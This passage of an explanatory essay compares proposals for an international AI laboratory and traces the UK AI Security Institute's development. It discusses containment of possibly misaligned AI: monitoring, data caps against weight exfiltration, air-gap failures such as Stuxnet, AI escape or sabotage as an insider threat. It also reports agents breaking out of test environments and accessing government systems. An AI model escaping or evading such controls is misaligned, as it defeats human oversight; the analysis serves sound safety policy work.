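Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out a more detailed plan in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They wanted a public institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and also strengthen Europe's economy from its first day. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had already called for Europe to pool its AI resources as it did for CERN.

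The institution would run two kinds of programme. Most open research would take place at universities, companies and other partners across Europe, under directors with wide freedom to choose whom to fund. In-house teams at a central facility would do sensitive work, such as cybersecurity research that could be weaponized, and projects that need a stable team for years, such as training large models. Each programme would last five to seven years.

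The Centre had described the security requirements a year earlier in *CERN for AI* (2024). Juijn, Pataki and colleagues suggested RAND's two lowest security levels for most of the research and the third and fourth for sensitive work. The two lowest would keep out amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The fourth should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies, but not necessarily one that a government had made a top priority. They thought the institution might need the fifth level, or a third, more secure tier, as its systems became more valuable.

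The founders would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at one of two levels. Full members would pay more, vote, and access the most sensitive models, while partial members could take part only in less sensitive work. An existing member would guide each applicant through the process. The board could suspend a member's vote or restrict its access to technology, and could expel it for a serious breach such as sharing technology without permission.

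Petropoulos and colleagues also planned to restrict releases more as models became more dangerous. The institution would first publish its models for anyone to download. When that became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only as a service. Hogarth would have let nothing leave until it was provably safe, so his staff would have had to meet the hardest condition before the first release.

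The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Juijn and colleagues had calculated that to be competitive by 2026 it would need around 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, housed at no more than five sites. That is a large sum for a European research body, but not for the AI industry. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that in January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said his company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year.

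The European plan differs from the Island more than Brundage's does. The institution would be an additional AI developer, and nobody else would have to stop or join. It could reduce the danger from superintelligence only if it found better ways to make AI safe and other developers adopted them. Petropoulos and colleagues hoped that customers would prefer AI they could trust, which is plausible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool. That preference is much less likely to influence a company that thinks it is a few months from superintelligence.

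The plan's governance rules would include thresholds at which the institution would introduce security clearances, stricter vetting or a more centralised structure. If AI became dangerous enough, part of the institution could look quite like Hogarth's facility, but it would still have no power over its competitors.

The Commission has since announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a scheme to help scientists use AI. Responding to a consultation on AI in science, the Centre for Future Generations argued that Europe's slow adoption of AI reflected a deeper problem, the lack of trustworthy AI made in Europe. It cited its proposal for a CERN for AI as a way to address this.

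### A ban that applies to everyone

Brundage and the Centre both assumed that a well-run public project could develop very powerful AI safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought this was too dangerous to try. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They published their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), in the proceedings of a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

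Their main objection to a joint laboratory is that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and an international body wouldn't either. Guards and an air gap might keep thieves out, but the scientists still wouldn't know what goals their system had. Scher and colleagues wrote that developers cannot adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Their proposal, like MAGIC, called for governments to act before anyone trained a dangerous system. Once one existed, governments would have to control every use of it as well as further training, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

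One reply is that scientists in a secure laboratory could use early human-level AI to solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues called relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". The early systems might be too weak to find a solution, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need a reason to trust answers from systems they did not yet know how to align.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its executive council. Three rules would apply to training:

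- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would work under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train without permission.

The MAGIC paper had suggested the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but exempted the facility it proposed. Scher and colleagues would make no exception. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal under that limit.

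As algorithms improve, people could train more capable AI within a fixed compute limit, so the agreement would also prohibit some research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the limit in a little over four years, and eventually people could train dangerous AI on home computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hoped to keep the prohibition narrow and would allow work on specific uses such as self-driving cars.

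Their proposal leaves some room for supervised research. People could go on using existing AI, scientists could presumably study it, and approved developers could train medium-sized models by known methods while inspectors watched. Scher and colleagues also listed a joint, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, along with wide agreement that alignment methods work and a field of alignment research with years of successes.

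Those conditions might be very hard to meet during a ban, because alignment researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they could legally build. MAGIC's step-by-step plan would give them better evidence, but also more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. People who are confident that scientists would notice danger in time will tend to prefer MAGIC, while those who expect the warning signs to be unclear will prefer the ban.

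Scher and colleagues admitted that governments were not worried enough to sign their agreement, and they listed its drawbacks. Members would give up useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would lose its lead. They thought these drawbacks were worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction.

### Inspectors instead of scientists

Some campaigners for binding international limits on AI, or "red lines", have a more political objection to a CERN for AI, which they consider a distraction. A merger of the leading companies during a pause might make the world much safer, but the campaigners think the companies' chief executives would never agree to it. Governments might well pay for a new public laboratory, but the existing companies would carry on racing. A centre for safety research with no power over the companies couldn't make them use its findings.

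These campaigners prefer a treaty that sets limits, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and supports inspections. They don't think governments need to settle the technical details first. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every threshold, then set up an office to help define them.

The argument works well against the European plan, which would not restrict any other developer. It is weaker against the Island, because Hogarth wanted a ban too. It also assumes that a lack of enforcement is a bigger problem than a lack of knowledge. Nuclear inspectors look for known materials that they can weigh, but AI inspectors would have to decide which abilities were dangerous and test for them reliably, which would take a good deal of research. Companies could continue that research under inspection as long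 as they stayed within the red lines. The argument is even compatible with a merged laboratory, if governments could combine the laboratory with a real pause.

### A supervised slowdown

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan that combines inspection with continued development. It is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

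*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of the contributors, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would find almost all of the world's AI chips, move them to licensed data centres, and let each other's auditors inspect the work there. (A later section examines whether this is possible.) Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would go on training AI in these data centres, under a limit on its abilities that both governments would raise at the same time. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these systems would then work on alignment, and nobody would build anything smarter until that work had succeeded.

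The plan therefore relies on the idea that Scher and colleagues called a gamble. The contributor conceded that the AI systems doing the research might themselves be misaligned. Until people had good reason to trust them, safety would depend mainly on keeping them confined. Network connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, guards would search everyone who came and went, and AI from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. The contributor thought these measures could contain a system as clever as a top human expert, but not a superintelligence.

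These data centres would have a lot in common with the Island, but there would be many of them, run by competing companies. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The authors also wanted to spread power over more companies and countries. They proposed that each country regulate its own companies, without a single global regulator, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

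The contributor gave several reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Arms-control treaties often collapse within a few decades. A government might also hide a small share of its chips, and the group estimated that a secret project using them could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. In the meantime, better chips and algorithms would make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues share some of these worries, but they would limit algorithmic progress by restricting the research.

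According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors see a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like the plan, and about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if they do. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, but people who find a 10% risk of extinction intolerable will probably not be reassured by those odds. The authors call it the least bad plan they know.

The companies also might not stay private. One reader commented below the announcement that if American politicians believed superintelligence was close, they would probably use powers they already have to take over the companies. The slowdown might then turn into two rival government projects, one in each country, which is neither the Island nor what Kokotajlo's group wants.

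### No central control

Adam Thierer argued against global control of AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (June 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He was writing about global controls in general, not Hogarth's essay, but most of his argument applies to the Island because it would be an extreme form of such control.

One of Thierer's objections concerns risk substitution, in which reducing one danger creates another. An authority that could stop every dangerous AI project in the world would need to know a great deal about what scientists and companies were doing and have the power to punish those who disobeyed. Whoever ran it might abuse that power. Thierer also considered bans and pauses futile, because many countries would never give up abilities that their adversaries were developing. He wanted the United States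 to keep up with its adversaries.

Thierer favoured spreading governance across many bodies rather than giving it to a central authority. Governments would talk to one another continually and make agreements about specific malicious uses. Professional bodies would write standards, and other organisations would look for risks and publicise them. Much of this would be "soft law", meaning norms and informal agreements that no court enforces. Hogarth wanted to treat God-like AI like the most dangerous virus research and narrow AI like new drugs. Thierer's approach would restrict developers less than either of these models, since they would not generally need permission in advance.

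Supporters of strict controls concede much of this. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse a system for monitoring computers and tracking researchers, but they think a private company with its own superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Brundage accepted that a joint project might become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy. The contributor who introduced Plan A wrote that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and that even limited efforts to prevent it have caused poverty and deaths.

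Decentralisation also offers some protection against shared mistakes, an advantage its critics tend to underrate. If many groups develop AI in different ways, they need not all adopt one group's mistaken theory of safety. Competitors and outside scientists have good reasons to look for the error. At an exclusive facility, the people best able to spot a mistake would mostly be colleagues of those who made it.

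The disadvantage is that many developers also have many chances to cause a disaster. Societies have usually learned to handle dangerous technologies by improving the rules after accidents, which works if the accidents are small enough to recover from. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would be, because attackers might use AI to create weapons before anyone had built a defence, and because nobody could reverse a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. Soft law offers little protection against either, since companies can ignore voluntary standards and one company that does so could be enough to cause a disaster.

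Whether this matters depends partly on how likely superintelligence is. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, criticised the phrase "God-like AI" in December 2023. One reasonable objection is that the phrase assumes the technology will have almost unlimited power, which would make nearly any restriction look justified. Calling the same technology "very capable software" would make the Island sound absurd, but neither name is evidence of what AI will be able to do.

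People who doubt that superintelligence is coming might still want a warning in case they are wrong. A public institute could look for signs of AGI without a monopoly or a treaty, and a government could close it cheaply if no signs appeared. But a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities, so they would rather set a cautious limit early than wait for a warning.

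Kokotajlo's plan revived this debate in 2026. Semafor (2026) reported criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a more detailed critical review, gives reasons to expect that an attempt to carry out the plan would fail by its own standards, and other reasons to expect that it would destroy things the reviewer cares about. The same distinction applies to the Island. Its guards might fail to contain a dangerous system, or they might succeed and leave a few officials in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

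In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered many of the plan's critics, writing that solutions to large problems often have serious drawbacks and that people should not equate every such drawback with authoritarianism. Mowshowitz told those who thought governments would never adopt the plan to start working on an alternative. That is fair, but Thierer had already offered one in 2023. The disagreement is over whether many separate institutions could react quickly enough to a superintelligent system, and experience with weaker AI can't settle that.

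The positions differ on four questions: whether a facility could prevent theft and contain a superintelligence, whether isolation would make the AI safer, whether governments could stop dangerous work elsewhere, and whether the United States and China would both join.

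## What the British government set up instead

No government has built the Island, passed the ban on work elsewhere that it would need, or established the proposed monopoly. But about nine weeks after Ian Hogarth published his essay, the British government made him chair of its AI taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) later that year. Hogarth brought his concerns and his knowledge of the industry into government, but the evidence does not show that the institute is a modest version of the Island.

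### London in the spring of 2023

The government had planned the taskforce before Hogarth's essay appeared. In March 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and in April it committed an initial £100 million. Ministers wanted Britain to profit from AI as well as to make it safer. The essay may help to explain why safety became the taskforce's main job.

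Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was also hearing about AI from other people. The pause letter had come out in March, and on 24 May he met the heads of leading AI companies at a roundtable. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official review of a job he took later, describes the roundtable as his only direct meeting with Anthropic while in office. Any of these could have made him more interested in safety, and it isn't possible to tell from the order of events which of them did.

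Proposals for an international AI institution were circulating in London at the time. In early June, newspapers reported that Sunak would raise the idea of an international AI body with President Joe Biden in Washington. The visit led to a plan for Britain to host a summit on AI safety, a much smaller undertaking.

On 13 June the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for a national AI laboratory named Sentinel, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023). Sentinel would replace the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which they thought had failed to keep the country at the cutting edge. The institute's director, Adrian Smith, called their comments ill-informed. Sentinel would work with private companies to test AI systems and learn how to control them.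 It would "loosely resemble" a CERN for AI and aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

AISI resembles Sentinel more than it resembles the Island. Blair and Hague wanted a national body with technical staff that would complement the companies' work and give Britain influence over international rules. They did not propose to stop anyone from building AI systems. The resemblance does not prove that Sentinel influenced AISI, because the government had already planned the taskforce, which Blair and Hague also wanted it to strengthen.

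Gary Marcus had been making the CERN comparison since 2017, so it doesn't trace back to Hogarth either. Blair and Hague used it mainly to argue that a laboratory had to be large. They pointed out that DeepMind alone had been spending about £1 billion a year before its merger with another part of Google, and thought it better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter globally.

### Hogarth's taskforce

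The government appointed Hogarth on 18 June. Its press notice that day, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, described him as a leading authority on AI. It mentioned his annual reports on the field, his visiting professorship at University College London, the concert service Songkick and his venture capital fund, Plural, but not the essay or the Island.

His views were publicly known, though. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, noted that he had criticised how fast companies were developing advanced AI. The government presumably knew this when it hired him, and may have hired him partly because of it.

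When Hogarth accepted the taskforce job, he said AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He had made the same complaint in his April essay, where he counted the safety researchers at the large laboratories, and this is the best documented link between the essay and the taskforce. The taskforce would spend public money on safety research.

He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He also agreed to sell his personal holdings in any company building foundation models or tools to make them safe. He had planned to keep backing safety start-ups, but the taskforce might have become one of their customers.

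The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small team with authority to make decisions quickly, led by another venture capitalist, Kate Bingham. Hogarth had chosen CERN as a precedent for its lack of a profit motive, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded by placing large orders with drug companies that hoped to make a profit.

The AI taskforce would rely on private companies as well. They had promised it early or priority access to their models for safety research.

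A budget of £100 million was generous for a team of researchers, but it would have covered little of the cost of an Island. By Hogarth's estimate of training costs, it would have paid for about one leading model, leaving little for staff or a secure building.

### From taskforce to institute

By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit ended, Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair. The government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the taskforce had spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

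The institute would test new models before and after release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. It would also do safety research and share information with other countries. The government said its purpose was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Singapore and the United States, which was setting up its own institute, agreed to work with the British institute on testing.

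Hogarth had wanted governments to control AI by restricting access to the most advanced chips. The British government instead bought chips for researchers and gave the institute priority access to a £300 million network of computers that would increase the country's public AI computing power thirtyfold. This helped scientists study AI but did not slow the companies developing it.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the institute in statements that the UK government published with its announcement. A company may want an independent expert to find a problem before its customers do, so this approval doesn't mean the testing was weak. But the three leaders would probably not have welcomed the Island, which would have outlawed what they were trying to do.

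On 14 February 2025, the new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, interpreted this as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in writing that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI but also "from the models themselves", and that the government could not afford to ignore them. His account was broader than the institute's new name, which could suggest that it would now deal only with criminals, terrorists and hostile states. The institute's later work supports him, because it has continued to study how people could lose control of AI systems. In December 2026, for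 example, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that oversight of the latest models was getting more difficult.

### How the institute differs from the Island

| | The Island | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds models | Experts inside the facility. Nobody else may try to build God-like AI. | Private companies. The institute's staff test models and do safety research. |
| Legal powers | A ban on attempts elsewhere. Hogarth did not say who would enforce it. | None over developers. The institute cannot demand a model or stop a release. |
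| Access to company models | Mostly unnecessary, because no company could legally build God-like AI. | Voluntary. Companies often share models before release but can refuse. |
| Security | An air gap and the best security that humans can build. | No single isolated site. Companies guard their own models. |
| International membership | An intergovernmental body. No named members. | A British government body with foreign partners, including the United States and Singapore. |

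Hogarth compared AI with biology and proposed drug-style approval for narrow AI. AISI tests AI models a little like a drug laboratory, but companies don't need its approval to sell them. Britain's rules for the most powerful AI are therefore looser than those Hogarth proposed for narrow AI.

One likely reason is that Britain could not have created the Island alone. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is in London, so Parliament could in principle forbid it to train certain models there, but its American owner could move the work abroad. The government needed no treaty to set up a testing team, which it assembled in four months.

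AISI could still help anyone who later wanted to build something like the Island. Someone would have to decide whether a system was safe enough to leave the facility, and before 2023 hardly any government employed people who could make that judgement. AISI has trained such people. It has also shown that governments can hire researchers from the leading companies, as Hogarth assumed in his plan.

### An institute that has to ask

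Three years after its launch, the institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic praised the institute at its launch and looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but in the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

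In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour had promised to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Ritchie argued that the promise had rested on forecasts of dangerous abilities, and that those abilities had since arrived. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on the safety of frontier AI.

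The institute has not asked for one in its work on standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it listed practices that it thought companies urgently needed to adopt, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". That is a sensible position for a body that needs companies to share their unreleased models, but this need also gives the government's best-informed AI experts a reason not to antagonise the companies they test.

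Later that month, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for Parliament's in-house magazine, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but said it was "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

The Commons committee gave a fuller answer on 18 November. It praised the institute's work as "invaluable" and pointed out that it is not a regulator. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may still decline to hand over a new model, keep quiet about an accident or carry on after the institute has judged a system unsafe. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of:

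- a legal right to examine models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- sufficient controls on training and on the use of a model inside the company that built it
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The gap in controls on training and internal use is the closest to Hogarth's concern. The committee had a practical reason to raise it, since AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. But it proposed to fix the gap with laws that apply to companies in their existing locations and an international convention on AI safety. None of the five approaches it recommended was a shared laboratory.

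Members of Parliament have also had some trouble overseeing the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request made in July was not confirmed until that week. Moving experts into government provides the democratic oversight that Hogarth wanted only if elected politicians can question them.

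More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It has therefore explicitly rejected that part of Hogarth's proposal, at least for now.

### The directors' letter

At the end of that September, Jade Leung, who had helped to set up the institute, stepped down as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office attributed the change to personal circumstances and said she would continue to give strategic advice as vice-chair. De Zoete remained director, with Nate Burnikell as director of research.

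On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that nobody has a method for making an AI model consistently do what its developers intend. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it.

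The directors supported this with figures from the companies, and *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of them. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its researchers' use of AI agents in September at about twice what it paid the researchers, not counting shares. The first figure is more relevant to the directors' argument because the second measures how much AI OpenAI's staff used, not how much they achieved with it.

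De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only "once it is already under way" (quoted in Self's *Burnham*, 2026). This is a serious problem for an institute originally set up to prevent surprise. If a company's AI is improving itself inside the company, a test shortly before release may come too late. Hausenloy and his colleagues used much the same argument in 2023 to justify controlling AI during training.

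The letter's most widely quoted passages contain no request for an international facility, and Burnham did not propose one in response. He told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office set out four "guardrails" that he wanted other countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
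- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hoped to turn these into an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime, AISI would publish proposed international standards, and he offered its expertise to other governments. The companies would still build the models, but if those governments accept, AISI could become a shared testing service, something like the international role Blair and Hague had imagined for Sentinel.

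The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to another £500 million in the latest Budget for projects including frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Even if all of it went to AISI, it would be a small fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for a European CERN for AI.

### Geoffrey Irving's case for slowing down

Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist until he left to co-found Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence. He can speak more freely than AISI's directors. In an interview recorded on 29 June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that governments should slow AI development immediately, and ideally would have done so already. He thought superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, but that it might take 10 or 20.

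Irving said the leading companies' safety plans combine training a model to have a good character, using AI to help supervise other AI, and monitoring everything closely for signs of bad behaviour. He thought this might work. But all the evidence for it comes from systems that are not yet superintelligent, and he expected AI systems to change in important ways when they became more capable than the people supervising them.

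Irving gave an example from a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but wrote horribly racist poems. Irving acknowledged that newer models generalise better, so the example is only suggestive. He argued that developers should not count on good behaviour carrying over to a situation as new as superintelligence.

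Irving wanted governments to try three things. The first is building defences against biological and cyber attacks, which any country can work on alone. The second is arranging temporary pauses of at least a few months when a company is close to training a very dangerous model. During a pause, developers could move people and computers to safety research, or switch to safer methods that would otherwise be too expensive, such as algorithms that are two to ten times slower. The third and most ambitious is a treaty for a longer slowdown across several countries.

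A pause would ease the same competitive pressure that MAGIC was meant to remove, but none of Irving's three options included a shared laboratory. Under his plan, the companies would stay where they are and slow down together.

He thought this was more feasible than it sounds, because fewer than ten people, mostly company chief executives and political leaders, could slow AI substantially if they agreed to. The small number makes negotiation easier, but one refusal could ruin the agreement. Irving complained that the chief executives would only consider slowing down if everyone else did. He was less worried about the economic cost. People have barely learned to use the existing models, so he expected strong growth to continue for years even if nobody trained a new one.

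Irving also argued that many safety researchers should leave the companies and join governments or non-profits, where he thought each additional person would achieve more. At AISI he had found that governments often listen only to other governments, and that officials abroad took independent groups' research much more seriously when AISI presented it alongside its own. Irving was asking researchers to leave by choice, whereas Hogarth would have moved the experts out of the companies by making their work illegal anywhere but the Island. Researchers who followed Irving's advice would lose daily contact with the companies' unreleased models, which AISI still needs permission to see.

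## Whether the facility could keep thieves out and AI systems in

The Island's guards would have to stop people from stealing AI systems and research, and stop the AI systems from acting outside the facility. They could succeed at one job and fail at the other. Even if no spy could enter the laboratory, a scientist who worked there might follow an AI system's bad advice at home, and thieves would still have a reason to steal a perfectly obedient AI system.

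Most of the protections Miotti and Wasil proposed for MAGIC, such as closed buildings and security clearances, guard against human intruders. Some also help contain an AI system, as the table shows.

| Measure | Against theft | Against an AI system acting outside |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and searches | Stop intruders and people carrying out drives. | Little help, unless someone is carrying out a copy for the system. |
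| Staff screening | Finds some spies and people open to bribery. | Little help. An honest employee can still be misled. |
| Air gap | Blocks ordinary hacking over the internet. | Blocks direct access to outside computers. |
| Cap on outgoing data | Makes the weights slow to copy. | Stops the system from copying itself out quickly, but lets short messages through. |
| Monitoring the AI system | Little help, unless the thief works through the system. | Can reveal an attempt to get out. |
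| Emergency halt | Little help once a copy has left. | Stops the system if someone notices in time. |

Measures for containing AI systems are less developed than those for keeping thieves out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat an AI system that tries to escape or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to stop much of such behaviour too, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

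### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick for theft comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. They listed 38 ways to steal a model, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The five security levels that Brundage and the Centre for Future Generations used come from the same report, which defines each level by the attackers it should stop:

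1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
4. Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can carry out more than 100 of these a year.
5. Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which attempt only a handful.

An organisation has to meet all the lower levels before it can claim a higher one. At the fifth level, it would keep the weights on a completely isolated network behind eight layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. In mid-2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

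The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the third level's defences would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because the best operations stay secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of reported thefts therefore doesn't show that a laboratory is secure.

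Hogarth's Island would have a large advantage over an AI company because its staff could isolate every copy of its models. It would have no customers until it had a provably safe system to release. Companies have to keep their models online to serve customers, and RAND thought that protecting such models at the fifth level would require more research.

### Progress towards the fifth level

The fifth level was still a goal in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together about 100 security engineers and other specialists, some from the leading AI companies. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. They want companies to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

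The draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing shielded buildings and vetting staff. It also calls for AI chips with built-in protections that no manufacturer fully offers yet.

Companies' security still needed much improvement. Thiergart said in an undated talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's five security levels, has since proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States make a national effort to reach the top level.

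Thiergart and colleagues expect the fifth level to matter most when a company is close to automating AI research completely, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the best security will be ready at about the same time as the systems that need it, or slightly later. An international facility would face the same delays with chips and buildings, and governments would also have to agree on a treaty before construction began.

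### What Stuxnet showed about air gaps

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection, so the attackers used removable drives to bring the program in. It made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds, probably destroying about 1,000 of them, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

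Iran had good reason to protect Natanz and guarded it heavily. The site's air gap kept out ordinary hackers but not two determined states that could prepare for years. Stuxnet was not a unique case. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 sets of malicious software that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them.

Stuxnet is weaker evidence about stealing weights, because the attackers needed to get a small program into Natanz, whereas a thief would need to get a very large file out of the Island. But a hostile state could sabotage the Island's work without removing anything, by spoiling the safety research or altering a model so that it misbehaved later.

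No working laboratory can close every route in, because scientists need new chips, software updates and training data, and any of these could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but they admit that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering by a skilled attacker.

Air gaps also fail by accident. Government agencies that run secret networks test them automatically for unwanted connections to the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks made unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

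### How long it takes to steal a model

Limiting how fast data can leave the facility would make a model's weights much harder to steal over a network. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it over a link capped at one megabit (a million bits) per second would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days.

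That gives the guards three months to notice, but a thief may not need the whole file. RAND pointed out that some models still work well with only four bits per parameter, which halves the file. A quarter of the weights might be enough to give an attacker dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advised security teams to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it looks. On that assumption, the one-megabit link would leak the useful part in nine days.

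RAND suggested a much stricter limit at its fourth level. All connections out of the protected area could together carry no more data in a year than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is roughly 13,000 bits per second, about 80 times slower than the one-megabit link.

| Route | Whole model (1 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) | A tenth of the model (0.1 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
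| Link at one megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| RAND's 5% limit | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Portable drive at one gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 8 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

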